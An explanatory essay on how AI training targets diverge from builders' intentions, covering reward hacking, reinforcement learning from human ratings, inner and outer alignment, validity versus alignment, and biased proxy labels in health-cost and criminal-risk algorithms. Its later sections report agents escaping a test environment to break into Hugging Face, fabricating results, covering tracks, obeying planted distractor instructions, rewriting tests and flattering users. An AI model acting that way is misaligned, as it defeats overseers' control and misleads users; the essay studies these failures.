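# The gap between what an AI system is meant to do and what it actually optimises

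## From a builder's intention to a trained system

A machine-learning system has an intended purpose and a training target. The purpose is what its builder designed it to do, stated in words, such as diagnosing need, answering questions or completing tasks. The training target is a number, and training adjusts the system to raise or lower it. The number is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. A system can get better at the proxy without getting better at its purpose, a problem engineers encountered long before chatbots existed.

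The best-known case dates from December 2016, when *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, described an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other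 boats and went the wrong way round the track.

Nothing in the learning went wrong. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing on that assumption. Later accounts place the mistake slightly differently. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn but can also change which strategy is best. In this case, the shaping reward came with the game. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such episodes, place more emphasis on the track. They think the agent would probably not have circled forever without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. Both readings seem right, but the second is less obvious because it means that nobody can judge a reward by its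 formula alone.

### Five links from claim to use

The boat is an easy case because one step failed and the rest held. More generally, five links connect what a builder tells people with what people get:

1. The public claim: what the builder tells others the system does.
2. The intended property: the quality behind the claim, such as racing skill, health need or helpfulness. When nobody can observe the quality directly, researchers call it a construct.
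3. The training target: the number that training raises or lowers.
4. The learned behaviour: what the system does once training ends.
5. The actual use: what people do with the system, on whatever inputs they bring to it.

Public claims about a system tend to be broader than the property that was measured. OpenAI was not selling its boat-racing agent, but people would take a high score on a racing benchmark to mean skill at racing, even though this agent would have earned it by circling.

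Builders often have no choice but to train on a substitute for the property they intend, which is the step where the boat failed. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and getting back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues explain that wins are so rare that an agent with no other source of reward has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Sutton and Barto's 1998 warning that an agent rewarded for subgoals may reach those and never the real goal. The warning is sound, but it doesn't help much when the real goal is as rare as a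 NetHack win.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, count the choice of data as part of the proxy. Their example is a cow detector that learns from pictures of cows in grassy fields and then misses a cow standing on sand, even though the formula for scoring its errors may be faultless. They also note that the gap between score and purpose can close altogether when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success.

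An agent trained on the right target can still fail to learn the intended behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a copy of the boat race on a five-by-five grid. Each move loses one point, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow earns three, so an agent that steps off a tile and back on again gains a point every two moves without ever completing a lap. The environment also keeps a hidden true return, which stays at zero for that trick. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes training ten agents on the true return, because agents trained on the visible reward find the trick. All ten behaved well, but the result also depended on the discount rate, which sets how much less later reward counts than immediate reward. If the discount is too steep, the agent never learns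 to go round the track, even when it trains on the true return.

The remaining gap is between learned behaviour and actual use. OpenAI measured part of it for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model and forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT with a model trained on FLAN, a collection of public research datasets. Raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to customers' requests 78 percent of the time. The researchers think this is partly because public datasets favour tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

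### Three kinds of training, and the number each one moves

Modern language models usually go through several stages of training, and the number that moves is different in each.

Predicting the next piece of text comes first. The model receives text in small pieces, or tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training text already contains the answer, so the procedure can compute a loss at each position:

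loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models, Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

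The result is a model that continues documents. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B in this raw state was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as some web page might well have done. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Builders usually narrow the difference by applying the same kind of loss to a much smaller set of good answers. For InstructGPT, people wrote many of these answers by hand.

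Reinforcement learning from human ratings goes further, and it needs a number for "better answer". No formula supplies one, so builders train a second model, the reward model, to produce it. Raters see several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine, for InstructGPT) and rank them. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, and for each pair the reward model incurs a loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

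The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a difference of two gives about 0.88. This loss goes down as the reward model learns to score the raters' favourites higher. Then the language model itself writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes a second number up:

reward model's score − β × (distance from the starting model)

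The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Builders add the penalty because optimising a model too hard for a learned score can raise the score while making its answers worse, an example of Goodhart's law.

Training therefore increases a reward model's estimate of what a particular group of raters would prefer, minus a penalty for changing the system too much. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the preferences of the raters they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6 percent. The raters had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may misread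 what the user wanted. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI rather than people. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for this later training, the language model GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Like many builders, the Tulu team then trained directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

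Reinforcement learning from automatic checks replaces the reward model with a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training increases the average reward minus the same sort of penalty for moving away from a reference model. Apart from the penalty, the quantity being increased is the share of attempts that pass.

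*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how rewards of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one can change a model. The model writes sixteen answers to each question. The procedure takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the sixteen, and divides by their standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct answers and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. If all sixteen are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. That is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, says the main difficulty with automatic checks is finding rare successes, while with human ratings it is noisy and conflicting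 opinions. Judged by correct answers, DeepSeek's method worked very well, with accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rising from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

The reward in that run covered the correctness of the final answer and some formatting. It did not constrain the reasoning in between, which came out hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the version called DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower performance. Readers had wanted legible reasoning all along, but training did not favour it until the reward included it.

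*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets the builder work out what behaviour the training encourages. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so many builders combine methods, as DeepSeek did by adding learned reward models for general requests. A grader is whatever scores a model's output, whether a person, a test suite or another model, and some builders use graders that fall between automatic checks and learned reward models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies one such grader, a language model that judges whether an answer meets each criterion on a written list. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault. A fixed formula turns these judgements into the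 reward by adding the weights of the criteria the answer meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights.

### Two senses of "optimises"

All of this describes what training does to a model. "The system optimises X" can mean only that training selected the system for X, or it can mean that the trained system itself pursues X, and people easily confuse the two.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes being optimised from optimising, using the example of a bottle cap. Someone searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself does not search for anything. On the paper's definition, a system optimises only if it searches internally among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. An image classifier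 is heavily optimised for low error but generally does no optimising itself. Whether a system optimises depends on its internal workings and cannot be established from its behaviour alone.

Even when a system does pursue an objective, that objective may differ from its training target. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to navigate mazes, with a reward for reaching a door, in a world where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go for either. Outer alignment is their term for matching the training target to the programmers' intention, and inner alignment is their term for matching the model's own objective to the training target. The boat was a failure of outer alignment. Its score doesn't show whether inner alignment failed too,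 because the agent may have pursued points, pursued targets, or merely had a habit of turning in that lagoon.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a looser notion of pursuit, in which a motivation is a pattern in the model that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result. Motivations in this sense are used to predict behaviour and imply nothing specific about the model's internal mechanisms. The essay's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. Several different motivations could earn the maximum reward. The agent might seek reward itself. It might have a long-term aim that it can serve only if the company deploys it, and so seek reward as a means to that aim. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the same behaviour in training. An agent that cared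 only about passing the correct tests, which is closer to what the developer wanted, would score lower, because some tests contain mistakes and reward wrong code. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a model's habits of computation without becoming what the model chiefly values, but finding out which description fits a given model requires experiments on that model.

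## Validity and alignment are different questions

People may object to an AI system because it doesn't do what its builder said it would, which is a validity problem. They may also object because it does something they don't want done, even if it does it well, which is an alignment problem. Making the system more accurate fixes the validity problem but can make the alignment problem worse.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) treats validity and value-alignment as separate conditions that an algorithm must meet before anyone is justified in using it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to investigate a report of child abuse. A measure, test or model is valid if it closely reflects the construct that its designer intends to measure. It must also be accurate enough, both in training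 and in the real world. Value-alignment requires the system's goals and behaviour to comply with the collective values of the relevant stakeholders and communities, including the people it affects and the staff who work with it. The paper adds a third condition, reliability, which is how consistent the output stays across different users, times and conditions.

Coston and colleagues call validity a prerequisite for values such as fairness. If a court's risk score predicts re-arrest rather than reoffending, it is hard to say whether the score treats defendants fairly, because nobody knows how much of it reflects their conduct. Adjusting such a score to make it fairer may even backfire. This argument is convincing for prediction tools, but values can sometimes rule out a tool before anyone tests its validity. A police force that would never judge people's criminality from their faces doesn't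 need to know how accurate those judgements are. Coston and colleagues also say that their categories overlap.

### Evidence that a measure is valid

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, and they have a name, construct validity, for how well such a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to computer science. They treat construct validity as a matter of degree, which researchers support with several kinds of evidence. One of their main examples is the "value-added" model, which many US school districts use to score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Here the construct is teacher effectiveness. The main tests are these:

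- Face validity: do the scores look plausible? One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.
- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? Pupils' test results are only part of what a good teacher achieves.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated? Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.
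- Discriminant validity: does it pick up some other construct by mistake? A measure of social class that tracked gender perfectly would fail.
- Predictive validity: does it predict related things that did not go into it? Measurements of height, for example, should give some idea of people's weight.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the scores? Value-added scores encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

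Jacobs and Wallach also list hypothesis validity, meaning that the measurements support substantial theories about the construct. They admit that it is hard to separate from predictive validity.

Consequential validity differs from other kinds of validity because it brings in values. In an example from Jacobs and Wallach, a kitchen designer sets the height of a countertop by the standing height of a client who uses a wheelchair. The designer may have measured standing height perfectly, but Jacobs and Wallach, following an older argument in psychology, count the useless countertop against the validity of the measurement. Validity then includes a good part of alignment. It is easier to keep the two questions apart if we say that the designer had a valid measure of standing height but a poor measure of where this client could reach.

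### Aligned with what?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six things a system could be aligned with. The first is instructions, which an agent may follow too literally, as in the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Following the intention behind an instruction avoids this, but people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things.

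The agent might instead follow revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour shows they prefer. Gabriel objects that many different preferences could explain the same behaviour. People also choose things that harm them, and they may adapt to long deprivation by wanting less. Informed preferences, which a person would have if rational and well informed, avoid the mistakes, but such a person could still want to hurt others. The fifth candidate is a person's interests, or what is objectively good for them, but stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

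The sixth option is values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Gabriel favours this option because moral principles can combine respect for people's wishes with limits on harm. He concedes that it is still hard to decide which values to use and who should choose them. Coston and colleagues define alignment in this sixth sense, whereas many technical researchers mean the second, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is aligned.

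### The four combinations

A system can be both valid and aligned. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests agents that work through a computer's command line by planting extra instructions where the agents will come across them. Some are cues that bear on the user's task, and others are distractors, which ask for something the user never requested. In one task that the paper describes in detail, three leading agents all used the cue, but only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the distractor. This is only one task, but both Anthropic and the user would want this sort of behaviour.

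A valid system can be misaligned. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, give the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online. A recommender that maximises clicks may work just as its designers wished, and critics may still call it misaligned with social values such as cohesion and truthfulness. But its validity depends on what the company claims it does. If the company advertised it as showing people what they most value, the same software would also have a validity problem.

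The Epic sepsis model is an example of a system that fails to meet a good aim. Doctors and patients both want early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) reports that outside researchers then found that its risk estimates were poorly calibrated in other hospital settings and that it discriminated against under-represented groups. The model was therefore aligned in its aim but only partly in its behaviour. Fully aligned systems that don't work are hard to find, because a system that doesn't work will usually treat somebody badly. This supports the view that validity comes first.

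Michigan's MIDAS algorithm, which was supposed to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits, was neither valid nor aligned. It failed to identify fraud, and its mistakes harmed people who had done nothing wrong. It falsely flagged over 20,000 cases. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had two young children and had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him.

### Do worries about alignment presume systems that work?

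Raji and colleagues think researchers and policymakers have paid too little attention to whether AI works. They started with a database of over 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and its failure caused the reported harm. Then they sorted the failures into four categories.

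The first family is impossible tasks. Some are impossible in principle, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others are impossible in practice. Raji and colleagues put much of predictive policing in this second group because accurate records of where and when crimes occur do not exist.

Engineering failures are mistakes of design or execution, or missing safeguards. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that ran English exams in the UK, used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the test. It classed 97 percent of UK tests as suspicious, and the British government began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. Idaho's formula for disability assistance was a failure of execution. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data, and they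 used the rest.

Post-deployment failures appear once a system is used in the real world. A language model in Google's search engine, for instance, could not handle negation, so someone who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things not to do. Post-deployment failures also include those caused by deliberate attacks and by uses the designers had not planned for.

The last family is communication failures. ScaleFactor, a start-up, claimed that its AI could replace accountants, but dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. Amazon promoted its facial recognition product with confidence thresholds of 80 or 85 percent, then told critics that police should set the threshold to at least 95 percent.

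Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases in which AI had failed, so the cases cannot show how often AI fails. They do show that many systems in use did not do what people said they did. Raji and colleagues use this finding to criticise alignment research. They argue that people who worry about badly chosen objectives assume the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the main difficulty is choosing the right one. In 2022 they called such worries extremely premature.

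The strongest agents of 2026 work well enough to make that judgement out of date. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, an agent running on OpenAI's models was attempting a cybersecurity benchmark in July when it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and reported that multiple agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, which described the attack as "outside intended scope" but justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

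METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents came from an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In some, agents escaped from restricted environments, and in others they made up results or covered their tracks. We can't calculate a rate from this count, but it shows that competent misbehaviour happens.

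*No More, No Less* compares capability and alignment scores across models. The most capable agent it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment score was much closer to its capability score. Across all the agents, the two scores were only weakly related. The most common fault was doing too much, as many agents stayed on the user's task but also carried out instructions the user had not given. Better performance at a task is therefore poor evidence that an agent will respect the task's limits.

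The charge also misdescribes worries about inner alignment, which concern a model learning a different objective from its training target. These worries presume that the system is competent but that its builders, contrary to the charge, cannot get it to carry out whatever objective they state. That fairly describes the Hugging Face incident. But Raji and colleagues are still right about many ordinary systems. Predictive policing, for example, would need crime records that are missing, and a stronger model does not create them.

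Other evidence from 2026 is kinder to their view. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They generally took at least thirty attempts from a model at each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias. Hägele and colleagues found that the share due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Within one family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share due to variance stayed level or rose. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more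 like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

The finding about long reasoning seems solid, but the measure doesn't fully support the conclusion. Bias here means consistent departure from the right answer, so a model that always lacks some fact looks the same as one with a wrong goal. Variance's share of the error can also rise while the total number of mistakes falls. The leading models in these experiments date from 2025, before the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

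### Is every unwanted behaviour misalignment?

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. It gives the mundane example of a model that tells someone to walk to a car wash instead of driving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly narrower definition. It requires a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context, so a single freak accident would not clearly count.

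A hypothetical navigation app steers drivers away from collisions, and its makers have tested their latest changes on past and simulated traffic. For each collision, the app limits diverted traffic to the capacity of the alternative road. One icy day, seven collisions happen within half an hour on a road out of a ski resort. The alternative is a county road that can take 400 vehicles an hour, but the app applies the limit to each collision separately, so it allows 2,800 an hour. The county road has no mobile reception, so the app does not detect the jam and keeps sending cars. Within two hours it has diverted 5,000 vehicles, and hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow.

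Nobody intended the 14-mile jam, so on the broadest definition the app was misaligned. That label doesn't help anyone find the fault, which was a limit applied to each collision instead of to the road. The app was supposed to help drivers avoid congestion but caused it instead, so the failure was one of validity. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on how AI might cause harm, lists accidents separately from misalignment, and the jam fits best among the accidents.

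Narrower definitions of misalignment require competence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines misaligned behaviour as unintended but still competent. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it has a problem with its ability, not its objectives. This matches the ordinary distinction between someone who cannot do a job and someone who is doing a different one. But applying the definition requires knowing what a system is trying to do, which is often in dispute.

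*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early code-writing model Codex, proposed a test that avoids some of this difficulty. Under this test, a model is misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it could have given the preferred output and could tell which one the user wanted. The researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by three worked examples, which were either correct or contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since Codex wrote better code in other conditions, the researchers concluded that it was misaligned.

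The Codex paper considers whether unusual input had simply confused the model, but concludes that this was unlikely to have mattered much because the training data contained plenty of bad code. Its argument is weaker where it assumes, without showing it, that Codex could easily learn to recognise the instruction. Still, under the paper's test, the navigation app was clearly not misaligned, because it could not tell that the road was jammed.

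*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that people more often make the opposite mistake, blaming inability when a system has learned the wrong goal. In its main example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because the soldiers in its training data all wore hats and the civilians did not, and the child was wearing one. In that case, better aim would make the drone more dangerous. The essay extends the argument to chatbots that flatter users or make up facts, and to coding agents that rewrite tests instead of fixing the code.

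One reader asked in reply what would not count as misalignment on this account. Under OpenAI's test, some of the essay's own examples may not. A chatbot that flatters users can usually disagree with them too, so its flattery may well count. But the essay also allows that a coding agent may be sincerely trying to help and not understand that the user wants to keep certain files. If the agent cannot tell what the user wants, deleting the files is incompetence rather than misalignment.

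*When is misalignment just a bug*, by an engineer who tests chips and self-driving cars, argues that bugs and misalignment overlap but neither contains the other. A medical AI that misses a rare disease absent from its training data has a bug but is not misaligned. If it marks doubtful symptoms as resolved because doing so raises its reward, it is misaligned and also has a bug, which its builders can fix by improving the specification. Strategic deception, where the system adapts its behaviour to whoever is testing it, is misalignment that ordinary debugging may not find.

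In practice, graders have to decide from limited evidence. *ConflictBench* (2026), which places models in situations where human and AI interests conflict, counts a failed run as an alignment success if the model's written reasoning puts human welfare first throughout and the model fails only through lack of ability. This rule draws the right distinction but depends heavily on the written reasoning being honest. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, has its classifier assume a mundane error when in doubt, but notes that this assumption gets less plausible as models improve. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions, but that explanation is weaker if the agent can understand much harder instructions.

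Großmann objects to judging alignment by results at all. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and people can easily reconstruct one afterwards. Unless they fix the relevant intention beforehand, independently of the outcome, they can call almost any harm "unintended" and use misalignment to explain every failure without being able to predict any. He draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This would have looked aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later led to severe harm, judging the system by consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about it had changed.

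This seems right as a rule of evidence, but it is hard to apply because nobody can list every requirement in advance. *When is misalignment just a bug* describes a real delivery robot that stood still and stopped a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had written that a motionless robot could be unsafe, so if only written requirements counted, the robot would have done nothing wrong. A broader target, such as not obstructing people, would have covered the case and could still have been set beforehand. The navigation company could also have written "never send a road more cars than it can carry", and its limit for each collision suggests it wanted this. Großmann himself does not expect a fixed target to settle everything, since people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI.

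### Where the two questions meet

Validity and alignment overlap when a builder claims that a system does what its user intends, because testing that claim means testing alignment in Gabriel's second sense. Jha and colleagues call this idea of alignment "Task Reliability" and include OpenAI's work on InstructGPT under it. On their definition, a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect. The misdirected traffic and the missed disease would then both count as misalignment, and there would be little need for a separate word for validity.

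Validity and alignment can coincide only for the people whose intentions the validity claim covers. An assistant that helps a user defraud someone may do just what its builder promised and its user intended, but the victim has good reason to call it misaligned. Jha and colleagues name two other ideas of alignment that reach beyond the user. "Social Judiciousness" concerns whether a system creates or worsens harmful trends in society, and "Takeover Avoidance" concerns whether a powerful system optimises for undesirable effects in the world. The same improvement can look good under one idea and bad under another. Researchers who worry about misinformation may want models to make up fewer facts, while those who worry about takeover may object, unless the change comes with other safeguards, because it makes a model more competent without making its goals safer.

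## Prediction and ranking systems trained on a substitute

A prediction tool's training target is easy to identify because it is a column in a table, such as patients' medical costs or whether the police arrested a defendant again. Anyone with access to the data can compare it with what the builder says the tool predicts. The targets of social media feeds, mostly predicted clicks, replies and viewing time, are almost as easy to identify.

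A builder starts with records related to the construct that an organisation already keeps, usually for its own reasons, such as an insurer's records of what it pays. The builder chooses one recorded quantity as the label, which is the value the model learns to predict. The trained model gives each new case a score, and people act on it, often by setting a cut-off. Ordinary accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with the label, so they cannot detect a badly chosen label.

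### Cost in place of need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. These algorithms score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had a large academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could also see the algorithm's inputs, training target and scores, which outside researchers usually cannot.

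The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. It used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

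Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a score meant the same thing for both groups:

average outcome for White patients with a given score = average outcome for Black patients with the same score

Black and White patients with the same algorithm score had roughly the same health care costs in the following year. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

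The algorithm could pass one test and fail the other because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less, and a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. A model that predicts costs accurately has to reproduce this difference in cost, whether or not race is among its inputs, so more data or a more powerful model would not have helped.

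To measure how much this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so it shows the size of the disparity, not what a better algorithm would achieve.

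A separate experiment comes closer to answering that. The researchers trained three models of their own in the same way but with different labels, and compared the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
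|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group. The model became better at finding sick patients, which was its purpose, and worse at finding expensive ones.

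Doctors did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, it would have been 26.9 percent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the disparity. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the original label. The new label cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

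There were reasons to choose cost as the label. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on things like primary care. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a better label, even if the only goal was to save money.

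The better labels are still substitutes. A health system wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and it assumes that these are the ones with the greatest needs. The study did not test this assumption, and some patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help them much.

### Arrests and foster placements

Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the cost label because the hospital also had records of illness. Courts have no comparable record of crime. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the American justice system, scores defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending, based on factors including their criminal history, associates and drug involvement. According to Jacobs and Wallach, its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition counts people the police arrest by mistake and misses everyone who reoffends without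 being arrested.

These errors do more damage because they fall unevenly. Coston and colleagues cite research that found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates. Some designers count only arrests that end in conviction, which removes some of the false arrests but does not recover the missed crimes. Comparing COMPAS with other risk scores doesn't help much either, because tools that use arrests share the same fault, and Jacobs and Wallach therefore expect them to agree with it.

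The data also leave out many of the people the score is for. A court learns whether a defendant is arrested again before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Builders often train and test on released defendants as if they were typical of all defendants. This can hide unfairness as well as inaccuracy. In an analysis of New York's stop-and-frisk policing that Coston and colleagues describe, error rates were equal across groups among the people police had stopped, but significantly unequal among all city residents.

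Child welfare agencies have an even harder problem, because their own decisions help create the label. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, named after a county in Pennsylvania, supports this decision by scoring the risk that the child will later be placed in foster care. The agency wants to know whether the child will come to harm, but a foster placement reflects what officials decided.

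The tool's developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, offered evidence for using placement. As Coston and colleagues report, children with higher scores at referral were also more likely to have a later emergency visit or hospital stay because of injury. The developers concluded that placement was "a reasonable proxy for child harm".

This is good evidence of its kind, since injuries that bring a child to hospital do not depend on the agency's decision to place the child. But it provides little information about neglect, which the agency also has to catch. The health-cost study gives another reason for caution, because medical costs rise with illness too, yet they understated the needs of Black patients. To rule out a similar fault, the developers would have to show that families with the same score have the same risk of harm, regardless of group.

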